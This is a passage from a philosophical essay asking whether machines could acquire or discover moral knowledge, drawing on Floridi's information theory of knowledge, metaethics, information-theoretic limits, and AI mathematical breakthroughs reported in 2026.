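For the 1700 machine, p is "slavery is always wrong" and q is the set of ten answers. Whether p is true and whether q explains it do not depend on the machine. The machine has to hold both the conclusion and the fact that the ten answers explain it. An archive that stored the conclusion and the reasons in separate files, with no link between them, would not qualify.

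Whether a machine can meet these conditions depends on what it takes to hold information. Floridi imagines a messenger who carries an encrypted message that she cannot read. He thinks one can reasonably argue either way about whether she holds the information in it, but he has no doubt that she would have to understand the message to *know* what it says. If holding information requires no understanding, a computer could meet all four conditions. But because knowing seems to him to require understanding, Floridi concludes that "current artificial agents cannot qualify as knowing subjects", even if they hold knowledge.

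Floridi was writing about the software of around 2010, when he also remarked that machines had the intelligence of a toaster. He considered systems that could explain their own operations, but set them aside because their explanations were meant to help people work with the software. It is still useful to distinguish such explanations from an account in Floridi's sense. A record of how a machine arrived at "slavery is always wrong" explains why the machine gave that answer, whereas an account explains why slavery is wrong.

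Other parts of his case are less convincing now that language models exist. Floridi bases a test on Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that written words give the same reply however often one questions them. To show that she knows why the yellow light is flashing, Alice has to be able to answer further questions about it. A manual can't do this, but a language model will answer as many questions about slavery as anyone asks. Some of its answers may be wrong, but so may some of Alice's. If the model still doesn't know anything, that must be because it doesn't understand its answers, and we can't tell from the test alone whether it does.

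Floridi also attributes a reasonable level of understanding to animals, "contrary to engineered artefacts", and says that this seems unproblematic. He doesn't explain there what a dog has that a machine lacks, which could be consciousness, a body, or a life that can go well or badly for it. Without an argument for this difference, his verdict on machines is more of an assumption than a result.

Floridi does not rule out that future machines could pass his own test for artificial intelligence and consciousness. When Selmer Bringsjord argued that foreseeable machines could pass it, Floridi replied in 2010 that he had doubts but that Bringsjord might be right, and repeated his earlier remark that "never" is a long time. One obstacle they discussed was that AI could not handle arbitrary questions in ordinary language, which language models can now do.

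The network theory can also give machines a more modest role. Dixon (2025), in *Towards informational social epistemology*, argues that search engines and algorithms belong to the networks through which people's information becomes knowledge. Dixon calls them artificial epistemic agents and holds them accountable for their effects, but not responsible, because they have no intentions. By accountable, Dixon means that people should evaluate them and improve their output. A moral machine could play the same role by supplying, for example, the tenth answer about slavery to someone who understands how all ten fit together.

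### From lucky guesses to doubt

Suppose a watch stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Someone who looks at it now and has no reason to distrust it gets the right time, and so has a justified true belief, but doesn't know what time it is. Philosophers call such cases Gettier problems, after Edmund Gettier. They arise because a belief can be both true and justified even when the justification has nothing to do with why it is true.

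Floridi argues that anyone who has the correct account of something is safe from Gettier problems, because a correct account must apply to the thing it explains. For example, an explanation of why metals expand when heated is correct only if it applies to the expansion of metals. Likewise, a valid proof necessarily proves its conclusion.

A critic could say that Floridi has only moved the difficulty, because people can easily hold an explanation that looks correct and isn't. Floridi partly agrees, admitting that his theory turns Gettier problems into sceptical ones. A person can't be certain from the explanation alone that it is correct. Floridi still considers this progress, since every theory of knowledge has to deal with scepticism anyway and his now has one problem to solve instead of two.

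This matters little for the kettle, since anyone can lift the lid and check. There is no comparable check for a new moral claim. Suppose people can erase their memories of someone who has died, and two machines consider whether doing so is wrong. One concludes that it always is, the other that it never is, and each gives ten answers to explain why. At most one of these accounts is correct. If one is, that machine holds moral knowledge and the other doesn't, but the two accounts may seem equally convincing to users and to the machines themselves.

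A defender of the theory could reply that people can know something without being able to show that they know it. Floridi mentions that philosophers disagree about whether knowing implies knowing that one knows. One of the machines might therefore have made a moral discovery even if nobody could confirm it, though this reply doesn't help anyone decide which machine to believe.

Floridi gives a separate response to scepticism in *Information, possible worlds and the cooptation of scepticism* (2010), where he argues that radical scepticism is harmless because it is redundant, while moderate scepticism is useful. Doubts about the two machines seem to be moderate, since the users want to know whether particular answers are correct, not whether the whole world is an illusion.

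Users can check some of the machines' answers, because an account consists of separate answers. Perhaps six of the ten are factual, such as whether erasing memories relieves grief and how many people regret it later, and researchers could study those. Two more might be steps of logic, which a computer could check. The last two might be moral, such as whether the dead have interests that the living can harm. If the machines agree on the first eight, their users at least know that the disagreement is about the last two, which they could not have learned from the verdicts alone. They still have to judge those two answers, and Floridi's theory of knowledge does not explain what would make them correct.

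## What would moral facts have to be like for a machine to learn them?

If two machines disagree about whether the living can harm the dead, either of them can be right only if there is something to be right about. Metaethics is the study of what that could be. In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) argue that what engineers should expect from a moral machine depends on the metaethics they accept. If moral facts exist independently of human minds, as realists believe, engineers can hope for a machine that works like a microscope, showing people moral facts they cannot see unaided. If not, a machine can at best do what people do when they form moral judgements, much as a weather model predicts an outcome from the conditions. Realists could build this second kind of machine too, so a machine that judges as people do is no evidence for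 either view.

### What the machine would be tracking

Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are natural facts of the kind that science and history investigate. Peter Railton starts with what is good for one person. He describes a traveller named Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If Lonnie knew everything about his condition, he would want himself to drink clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him even though he craves milk. Railton then treats moral rightness as roughly what would be rational from a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally.

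A machine could track facts like these. The 1700 machine's archive would include reports of revolts on slave ships and advertisements for runaways. Though written for other purposes, these are evidence of what enslaved people wanted. On this view, moral discovery would be much like medical discovery. The difficulty is that Railton's definition counts everyone's interests equally, and a planter could accept all the evidence about enslaved people's interests and still ask why those interests should count as much as his own.

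Non-naturalist realists, such as Derek Parfit, believe in moral facts that don't depend on opinion, and compare them to mathematical truths. On this view, moral facts have no location and cause nothing, so a machine couldn't observe them and would have to reach them by reasoning. The idea of discovery still makes sense, as it does in mathematics, but mathematicians agree far more about what counts as a proof than moral philosophers do about what counts as a good argument.

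The two kinds of realism may not lead to very different machines in practice. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, Railton says that the philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks reason alone can establish moral truths, reaches much the same ethics as he does. Both views have to fit the same features of moral practice, such as treating similar cases alike.

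Many authors in the 1700 machine's archive would have said that moral facts are God's commands. Railton replies that a being could be all-powerful and all-knowing and still have bad values. Its commands would be moral only if it were also good, so a machine that learned what God commands would still need to know what goodness is.

For constructivists, moral truths depend on what suitably placed reasoners would accept. T. M. Scanlon's version asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. A machine would be working out the result of a procedure, and it could find one that nobody had found before, as a chess player can find a forced win that the rules have always allowed. But the result depends on who counts as a reasoner. In 1700, a designer who left out enslaved people would have got a different answer from one who included them, and constructivists need to explain why the first designer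 was wrong. Kantians look for the explanation in rationality itself. Sharon Street, whose constructivism owes more to Hume, thinks that what someone has reason to do follows from that person's own values. If she is right, a machine with values unlike ours could reach conclusions that are correct for it but not for us.

Expressivists think that "slavery is wrong" expresses disapproval of slavery, so a machine would be tracking attitudes. Plain expressivism leaves no room for moral knowledge. A subtler expressivist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can adopt a thin notion of truth and call moral beliefs true without implying that they represent a moral reality. On this notion, to say it is true that slavery is wrong is just to say that slavery is wrong. In Simon Blackburn's account of moral improvement, people can admit that their attitudes would be better if they knew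 more or had more sympathy, and they can try to change them. A machine could help with this, for instance by showing a planter who prided himself on fairness that he would never trade places with the people he owned. He might call this a moral discovery. An expressivist could agree, but would not explain the machine's success by saying that it had detected a moral fact.

If expressivism is true, a machine may also need to have motivations. If a moral judgement is a kind of disapproval, or at least always involves some motivation, then a machine without motivations can only produce sentences that sound like moral judgements. Frank and Klincewicz point out that some philosophers say the same of psychopaths, who can tell right from wrong but don't care. Other philosophers think psychopaths do make moral judgements, and on their view a machine would not need motivations either.

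According to error theorists such as J. L. Mackie, moral claims are meant to state facts, but there are no moral facts, so every claim that something is wrong is false. If they are right, the 1700 machine and Gregory of Nyssa would both be mistaken about slavery, and the machine would have no moral truths to discover. It could still discover that error theory is true, which would be an important truth about morality but not a moral truth.

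One argument against moral facts is that even intelligent, well-informed people persistently disagree about ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other possible explanations for this disagreement. People may disagree about non-moral facts, such as whether God exists. Self-interest or fear may distort their judgement. Moral facts may also be complicated natural facts that are hard to establish. A machine could help test the first explanation by finding out how much disagreement remained once both sides accepted the same non-moral facts. If a lot remained, that would count somewhat against moral realism, but the other two explanations could still account for it.

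### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. "Enslaved people suffer" does not logically imply "nobody ought to enslave people". The conclusion follows if one adds that nobody ought to make people suffer in this way, but that is another moral claim. The ship's log carried the information that the captain did wrong only when combined with a moral premise like this.

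Strictly, logic allows some steps from "is" to "ought". The logician A. N. Prior pointed out that if tea-drinking is common in England, then either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. This inference is valid but useless, because concluding that New Zealanders ought to be shot would also require learning that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, which contradicts the premise. A machine could derive a million such sentences without knowing anything more about ethics.

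The gap may affect only a small part of ethics. In Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), the blogger expects that discovering facts could settle almost all moral disagreements. One example is whether two identical copies of a mind have twice as much experience as one. But the post also lists basic claims that no fact seems able to prove or refute. One is that everyone's experiences matter equally, which, the blogger notes, implied in the 1700s that slavery was wrong. If that is typical, the facts a machine is best at finding would leave out what the critics and defenders of slavery disagreed about.

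Supervenience is the principle that moral differences require other differences. It implies that the natural facts fix the moral facts, but not how they fix them, so a machine with all the natural facts could still lack moral knowledge.

Suppose only three yes-or-no questions about an act are relevant: whether everyone affected consented, whether it harmed anyone and whether it made a profit. Then there are 2³ = 8 possible kinds of act. A moral code labels each kind "permissible" or "wrong", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible codes. All of them satisfy supervenience, including one that permits everything profitable. Now suppose someone tells a machine the correct labels for seven of the eight kinds. Two codes still fit, and they disagree about the eighth kind, which might be harming people without their consent for profit. Choosing the simpler code might be a sensible way to guess, but neither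 supervenience nor the seven labels guarantee that the simpler code is correct.

Frank Jackson, another naturalist, draws a stronger conclusion from supervenience, namely that wrongness is a natural property. If we completely described, in natural terms, every possible situation in which an act is wrong, and joined the descriptions with "or", we would have a very long natural description that fits all wrong acts and no others. Jackson argues that two descriptions which necessarily apply to the same things pick out the same property, so the long description and "wrong" pick out the same one. Critics doubt this principle, because having three equal sides and having three equal angles seem to be different properties, even though every triangle with one has the other. Even if Jackson is right, nobody could write out the long description without already knowing which acts are wrong.

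Jackson identifies moral properties through "mature folk morality", which is what ordinary moral beliefs would become after thorough debate. A machine could try to predict how this debate would end, and its prediction might be new to everyone. But if the debate would end differently in different societies, there would be no single outcome to predict.

### How would anyone find out?

Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral judgements are not evidence of moral facts in the way that scientific observations are evidence of physical ones. A physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The proton helps to explain why she sees the trail. Suppose that someone else turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat and judges that this is wrong. What the children did and how the observer was brought up seem enough to explain the judgement. Adding that the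 act really was wrong doesn't seem to explain anything more.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts often do explain things. One of his examples is opposition to slavery, which first became widespread in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and North America, even though slavery was very old. A standard explanation, which he acknowledged historians might dispute, is that slavery in British and French America was much *worse* than earlier forms. If so, the badness of slavery helps explain why people came to oppose it. Harman could say that the particular cruelties explain this equally well and the word "worse" adds nothing. A naturalist like Sturgeon would answer that the badness consists partly of those cruelties, so an explanation that mentions them already mentions the badness. This reply works if naturalism is true, and in that case, as Frank and Klincewicz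 suggest, a machine might detect effects of moral properties that people are not sensitive enough to notice.

Non-naturalists can't give Sturgeon's answer, because they hold that moral facts have no effects. They face a problem that Paul Benacerraf raised about mathematics in 1973. If numbers don't cause anything, and knowledge requires some causal contact with what one knows, then nobody can know anything about numbers. Hartry Field later restated the problem so that it doesn't depend on that requirement. Mathematicians' beliefs mostly match the mathematical facts, and this match needs an explanation, because otherwise it looks like an enormous coincidence.

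The two versions affect information-based theories of knowledge differently. Dretske's theory requires a causal link, so it faces Benacerraf's difficulty. Floridi's avoids that difficulty because it requires an explanation of *why* something is so, which need not be causal. But Field's question still applies to it. If the 1700 machine gives ten correct answers about why slavery is wrong, we still need to explain how it came to give correct answers.

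Street's 2006 evolutionary argument makes the coincidence look worse. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people care about, including their children and those who return favours. If this influence had nothing to do with independent moral truths, people's values would match those truths only by luck, as if someone set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science, because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children is good in itself. She concludes that moral truths do not exist independently of what people value, so her argument threatens realism but not constructivism.

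Realists can answer that evolution doesn't seem to explain every moral belief. It is hard to see how caring equally about strangers on another continent would have spread anyone's genes. Railton argues more generally that nobody can prove they know things without relying on something they already know. People who start from complete doubt about science will never get out of it, and he sees no more reason to start there in ethics. This is fair, but science can explain why human eyesight is mostly reliable, since ancestors who misjudged the distance to a cliff edge tended to die. Realists have no equally good explanation of why the moral sense would be reliable.

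### What approval explains

A similar argument applies to machines, with training in place of evolution. Developers commonly train language models by asking people to rate or compare answers, then rewarding the model for the kinds of answers those people prefer.

1. Training makes a machine more likely to give the moral answers that its raters approve.
2. Raters approve the answers they find acceptable, whether or not those answers are true.
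3. Raters with the opposite opinions would have produced a machine with the opposite answers.
4. So approval explains the machine's moral answers, and moral truth need not come into the explanation.

If this is correct, a machine's statements about ethics are evidence of what its raters think, not of what is right. The same method that would train a machine to condemn slavery today would have trained it to defend slavery if the raters had been planters in 1690. Training on text alone does not avoid the problem, because the machine then learns to predict what the writers thought.

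The argument seems to prove too much, because raters also reward answers about geography, and nobody concludes that a machine's belief that Paris is in France is baseless. Raters can check geographical answers in an atlas, so their approval depends partly on the truth. Premise 2 therefore fails if moral approval also depends on moral truth. Suppose raters approve 80 per cent of true moral answers and 30 per cent of false ones, and an answer is initially as likely to be true as false. Their approval raises the probability that it is true to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73 per cent. In Scarantino's weaker sense, this approval carries about half a bit of information in favour of the answer. It would carry no information if raters approved true and false answers equally often.

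A machine could inherit whatever reliability people have, and might improve on it. If 101 raters are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. A machine could also avoid some of the biases that distort human judgement. Frank and Klincewicz mention scope insensitivity, people's tendency to care less about each victim as the number of victims grows. A machine also has no financial interests, such as money in the sugar trade, that could bias its judgement.

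This is the best reply to the argument from approval, but it works only if raters are right more than half the time. If each of the 101 raters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Most raters in 1700 might well have been wrong about slavery, and for shared reasons, whereas the calculation assumes that their errors are independent.

A planter might nevertheless reward a machine for being fair and consistent without foreseeing that it would go on to condemn slavery. His approval could not explain that verdict, because he didn't approve of it. We would have to ask why he approved of fairness. The doubt about the machine would then be a doubt about a human moral belief, and Street's argument applies to that belief as it does to any other. When a machine reasons from human starting points, its conclusions can be no more secure against that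 argument than the human beliefs are.

Railton thinks some of these starting points have support beyond approval. Cooperation that leaves everyone better off, for example, is justified independently of any one person's interests. He also says that aligning AI cannot mean giving machines "our" values, because there is no single set of them and average opinion has changed greatly in 200 or 300 years. A machine should be able to learn the most *justified* values. But because he might be wrong about ethics, he recommends building machines that keep to what well-supported theories agree on. This is sensible advice for a machine that has to act, but it would also keep the machine from making most moral discoveries, since a new moral truth is likely to lie outside what existing theories agree on.

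### Floridi's information ethics

Besides his theory of knowledge, Floridi has a theory of value called information ethics, in which everything is made of information and information is good. In *Information Ethics* (2008), a set of replies to critics, he uses "information" to mean the structure of things rather than true sentences about them. A stone is an informational object in this sense, even though it doesn't state anything. The theory therefore doesn't solve the problem of access merely because machines process information, since that argument confuses two meanings of the word.

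Information ethics holds that everything that exists has some value in itself, though often so little that other considerations easily override it. It defines evil as "entropy", Floridi's word for the destruction or impoverishment of things, not the physical quantity or Shannon's measure. People ought not to cause entropy, and they ought to prevent it, remove it and help things flourish. On this view, slavery would presumably be wrong because it impoverishes the lives of enslaved people.

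Brey (2008) objected that people don't normally think informational objects have value in themselves, so Floridi needs strong arguments to change their minds. Floridi answered that what people normally value is a matter of sociology, and that many people in history saw no value in slaves. He would rather treat everything as valuable until "proven guilty". The example shows that a lack of respect is no evidence of a lack of worth. But the slaveholders were wrong about beings who, unlike stones, suffer and make plans. A presumption in favour of respect can guide people when they don't know what has value, but it doesn't give them, or a machine, a way to find out.

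Brey also complained that the theory makes a human being no more valuable than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi replied that things can all have value without having equal value, just as all physical things have a size but are not all the same size. That answers the complaint, but a machine would then need some other source of moral knowledge to learn how much value each thing has.

Mok (2017), in *A Theory of Information Ethics in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that Floridi's theory can escape the naturalistic fallacy, an unjustified step from facts to values. Floridi had already answered this charge in 2008. He accepts that no "ought" follows from an "is", but only if reality is empty of value to begin with, since "a drained and dry container cannot fill itself". Following Plato and Spinoza, he believes that whatever exists is already good to some degree. Hongladarom (2008), in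 *Floridi and Spinoza on global information ethics*, finds no separation between the natural and the normative in Spinoza's system, and presumably none in Floridi's. Floridi welcomed this interpretation.

The reply avoids the fallacy by including the claim that existence is good among its premises. Critics can still ask how Floridi knows this, and he concedes that it perhaps takes a "spiritualistic form of naturalism" to find the idea attractive. A machine would have to know that existence is good before it could draw a moral lesson from anything else, and it is hard to say what data would teach it that.

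Mok also objects that the theory is open to relativism. Floridi thinks that describing a thing always involves a *level of abstraction*, a choice of which features to record, and that the right choice depends on the purpose. He denies that this makes all descriptions equally good. A child can use his father's shoes as ships in a game, but he can't sail to America in them. Mok is right to still want a moral justification for describing things as informational objects, because a description can suit an immoral purpose, as a slave trader's ledger did.

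### Knowing what one makes

In *A Defence of Constructionism*, Floridi argues that people know something when they can build or model it and connect the result to a correct account. He calls this view constructionism, which is different from the constructivism of moral philosophers. One of his principles is that only what is constructible can be known. Another limits what a model can show. If someone builds a robot that behaves like an ant, its success confirms a hypothesis about the robot, but the ant may work differently. Similarly, a machine could simulate a slave society and find out who suffers in it, but the result would directly concern only the simulation, and whether such a society is wrong would still be a separate question.

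Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, describes a special kind of knowledge that makers have. Alice knows that Bob's coffee is sweet because she put two spoonfuls of sugar in it, whereas Bob has to taste it or ask her. Some moral knowledge may be like Alice's. Someone who makes a promise knows that she now has an obligation because she has just created it. If machines can make promises, they could have this kind of knowledge too. But it covers only facts that could have been otherwise and that the knower has made true. If realists are right, nobody made slavery wrong, so nobody could know that it is wrong in the way Alice knows that the coffee is sweet.

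Constructionism is therefore an awkward basis for moral discovery. Floridi presents it as a middle course between discovery and invention, and says it makes no claims about reality in itself. In *Internet Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2003) extend it to ethics, arguing that the digital environment needs a constructionist ethics, partly because people make so much on the web. But even if makers need an ethics of their own, it doesn't follow that they know best what is right. A carpenter who built a slave ship, for example, could know the ship better than anyone without ever having asked whether he should build it.

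Floridi's theory of knowledge does not depend on his ethics. None of his conditions for knowing something mentions value, so one can accept them and still reject his view that even stones have some moral value. A defender of machine moral knowledge who does this needs another theory of what moral facts are. Railton's would be the most convenient because it bases moral facts on people's interests, and archives contain evidence of those interests.

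## Can processing information produce anything new?

An archive might contain plenty of evidence about what people owe one another, even if nobody has drawn the right conclusions from it. Premise 3 of the argument for machine moral discovery is that processing such material can reveal something that nobody has yet found in it. A theorem of information theory seems to rule this out, because by Shannon's measure no amount of processing adds information.

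### The data-processing inequality

Suppose X is what someone wants to know, Y is the evidence, and Z is anything computed from Y alone, with or without random choices along the way. Write I(X; Y) for the number of bits by which Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. The data-processing inequality is then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

In other words, Z tells us no more about X than Y does.

For example, let X be the answer to a yes-or-no moral question that is equally likely to go either way, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Let Y be the judgement of an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. After the adviser has spoken, the remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), or about 0.72 bits, so the judgement carries about 0.28 bits about X. A machine with only this judgement to go on could expand it into a 300-page treatise, but the treatise would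 carry no more information about X than the judgement did. It could also carry less. If the machine mistakenly reverses one verdict in ten, its answers are right 74 per cent of the time and carry about 0.17 bits. Readers would have no reason to be more than 80 per cent confident in the treatise's answer, even if they found it far more convincing than the bare verdict.

The limit depends on all the material a machine has. If it has many independent judgements, the limit is the information they contain together. If it can also question people or run experiments, it is no longer computing from Y alone. For moral principles that could not have been false, the inequality has nothing to limit, because the standard measure gives them no uncertainty.

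The inequality also doesn't measure what people learn by working things out. It limits what there is to find in the evidence, however much of it people have already found. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Only one pair fits, so by Shannon's measure anyone who has the number has no uncertainty left about the primes. But most people who look at 8,051 don't know that they are 83 and 97, and someone who works this out has learned something, even though the calculation added no bits.

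A single yes-or-no judgement contains nothing further for a machine to work out. Apart from adding random errors, the machine can only keep the judgement, reverse it, always answer yes or always answer no, and the last three are no improvement on the first. An archive of millions of pages is more like the number 8,051, whose factors, 83 and 97, have to be calculated. Processing the archive may likewise reveal conclusions that it implies but doesn't state.

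### The scandal of deduction

Logic raises the same puzzle. On the classical measure, a sentence carries information by ruling out possibilities. A conclusion that follows from its premises rules out only what they already ruled out, so a valid proof adds no information. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction, because it leaves logic and mathematics with no obvious point. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes a similar complaint from Michael Dummett, that anyone who accepted a theory's axioms would thereby know all its theorems.

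Carl Hempel argued in 1945 that a conclusion can be psychologically new to us because we had not noticed we were committed to it. Wittgenstein thought that in a good enough notation we could see what follows from what just by looking. A truth table is such a notation, with one row for every way the basic claims could be true or false. Ten claims need 1,024 rows, but 60 need more than a billion billion, which is too many for us to look through.

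D'Agostino and Floridi object that no machine would have time to fill in tables like these, and that there is probably no short cut that always works. They rely on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems have no efficient method of solution even though their solutions are easy to check. If the conjecture is true, human inattention is not the only reason logic is difficult, and it is not very helpful to insist that the premises "contained" the conclusion all along.

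Their own answer is to grade inferences by the temporary assumptions each one requires. Suppose a Quaker in 1690 knows that either kidnappers or soldiers seized a captive. If he learns that no soldiers were in the area, he can conclude that kidnappers did it. This inference has depth 0 because it uses only information he already has.

Suppose the Quaker can't find out who seized the captive, but he believes that kidnappers have no right to sell their victims and that soldiers have no right to sell their prisoners. It follows that whoever seized the captive had no right to sell him. To reach this conclusion, the Quaker has to imagine that it was kidnappers, draw the conclusion, and then do the same for soldiers. Neither assumption is part of his information, so D'Agostino and Floridi call them virtual information. This inference has depth 1, and deeper inferences require further assumptions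 inside the first ones.

For any fixed depth k, a computer can decide whether a conclusion follows in a number of steps that grows no faster than n²ᵏ⁺², where n is the size of the problem. If n is 100, and we ignore constant factors, the bound is 10,000 steps at depth 0, 100 million at depth 1 and a trillion at depth 2. With no limit on depth, the system becomes full classical propositional logic, and the bound becomes exponential.

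This is a good sense in which a proof can be informative, and it supports premise 3. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) adds that real reasoners can approach the ideal reasoner of the classical theory as their computing power grows. A machine could therefore discover consequences of people's moral beliefs that are too deep for those people to find themselves.

However, false beliefs have deep consequences too. A machine could start from the premise that people can be property and derive conclusions about inheritance that no lawyer had ever thought of. Old archives also contain authors who contradict one another. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that accepted both Gregory of Nyssa and the slaveholders could prove anything. It would first have to decide whom to believe, and logic could establish only that they can't both be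 right.

### What a limited observer can learn

A more recent theory covers learning from data as well as deduction. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a puzzle about AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without studying any human play. It started with only the rules and a learning method, both simple to describe, so by the classical measures it learned almost nothing, yet it plays better than any human.

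Their solution is to measure information for an observer with limited computing power. Consider all the programs that can predict some data X within a time limit T. For each program P, add its length in bits to the number of bits still needed, on average, to record the data with its help:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The best program has the smallest total. Its length is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures how much structure the observer can learn from them. The second term measures how much of the data still looks random to the observer.

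Computation can create information if we measure information relative to an observer with limited computing time. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. By Shannon's measure, the string contains no more information than the key. But an observer without the key can't distinguish the digits from random ones in a realistic amount of time. The new information here is useless because it is nearly all noise.

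Conway's Game of Life gives more reason to think that processing information can produce something new. Cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and shapes emerge that move and interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by running the rules, but an observer with limited power does better to learn what kinds of shapes there are and how they behave. The limited observer therefore ends up with more structure than the rules contain.

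A machine might learn something from historical records that no author put there. For example, it could find a pattern in how owning people changes the owners by comparing thousands of letters and court records, even if no author before 1700 had a theory of it.

The machine would have learned a fact about slaveholders, though, and would need a further step to reach a moral conclusion. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its relevance to any particular task. Slave law was elaborate, so a machine could learn a lot of structure from it and predict colonial courts' rulings very well without getting any closer to knowing whether slavery was wrong.

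### Mathematics in 2026

Machines have now produced new mathematical knowledge by processing information. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. The conjecture concerns how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the same distance occurs more often than mathematicians had thought possible. A week later, human researchers adapted the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture.

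The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The conjecture was that if such a map never sends two points to the same place when they are close enough together, it never sends any two points to the same place.

The AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which the mathematician Terence Tao describes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The counterexample is a map that sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this in a few minutes. Finding the map was much harder, because more than a thousand terms have to cancel, and Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it.

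The counterexample follows from the ordinary rules of algebra, so by the classical measure it added no information to them. But nobody had known that the conjecture was false. A geometric explanation came only afterwards. It starts from the fact that a cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. Tao still finds one step of the explanation somewhat miraculous.

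In October OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems out of about 4,000 it had given them (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the solved problems included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

After an earlier OpenAI result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal warned that the labs' approach could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. The unit distance proof did produce a new technique, so this doesn't always happen. Their warning is also about human understanding, whereas premise 3 requires only that processing can reach truths nobody had reached, which it can in mathematics. If a proof counts as an explanation of its theorem, as Floridi allows, these machines have also met premise 4 in mathematics.

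### Axioms and proof checkers

It doesn't follow that machines can do the same in ethics. Mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms and on which steps are valid, so a computer can check a proof that is written out in full. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof checker Isabelle to verify the counterexample on the day it was announced. No comparable program exists for the claim that nobody can own a person. A computer could check whether the claim follows from certain premises, but people would still disagree about the premises.

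Checking matters because machines make mistakes. Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solutions came with code that a computer could check. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and later withdrew three, and Zvi notes that the three came from a group without machine-checked proofs. Suppose a machine answered 4,000 open moral questions and got 372 of them right. It would have reached many new moral truths, but only about one in eleven of its answers would be right. Without some way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, neither the machine nor its users would know which to believe.

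Moral reasoning can get some of the benefits of mathematics without agreement on axioms. A mathematician who doubts an axiom can still accept that a theorem follows from it. Similarly, a machine could show that if everyone's suffering matters equally, then some common practice is wrong. It could also show that two principles most people accept contradict each other. A computer could check such results, and they could be new and important. They would not be enough for moral discovery, because a contradiction shows that at least one of the principles is false but not which one.

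### How hard is ethics to compute?

Even with agreed principles, working out what they require might take too long. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with an agent who wants to bring about the best outcome and can consult an oracle that gives the value of any plan. If the agent can perform four actions, there are 15 combinations, or 64 plans if the order matters. With 30 actions, there are more than a billion combinations even if order doesn't matter. The agent can't evaluate the actions separately and add up the results, because two actions that are good on their own may be terrible together.

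Real agents have no oracle and must predict consequences for themselves. One standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make which others more or less likely. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks, or even approximating them, is NP-hard in general, meaning that an efficient method for either would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Rule-based ethics has a similar problem, since no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of rules in first-order logic is consistent. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

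In October 2026 AI refuted a well-known assumption about hard problems, which raises the question of whether these conclusions still hold. The assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether a long list of conditions, each offering up to three alternatives, can all be satisfied at once. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports refutations by models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n).

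This grows more slowly than an exponential, but much faster than any fixed power of n. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out that the result therefore doesn't settle whether P equals NP. Stenseke's NP-hardness results still stand, as does D'Agostino and Floridi's argument, which assumes P ≠ NP, not the refuted hypothesis. The new algorithm doesn't help with the oracle either. If the values of plans follow no pattern, the agent has to ask about every plan, because any plan it leaves out might be the best.

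The practical gain also looks small. With a million variables, √log n is about 3.7, so if we ignore constants, the exponent is still about 270,000. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the algorithm can also count the solutions to a problem. Exact calculation in Bayesian networks is a kind of counting, so the algorithm might speed up some predictions of consequences.

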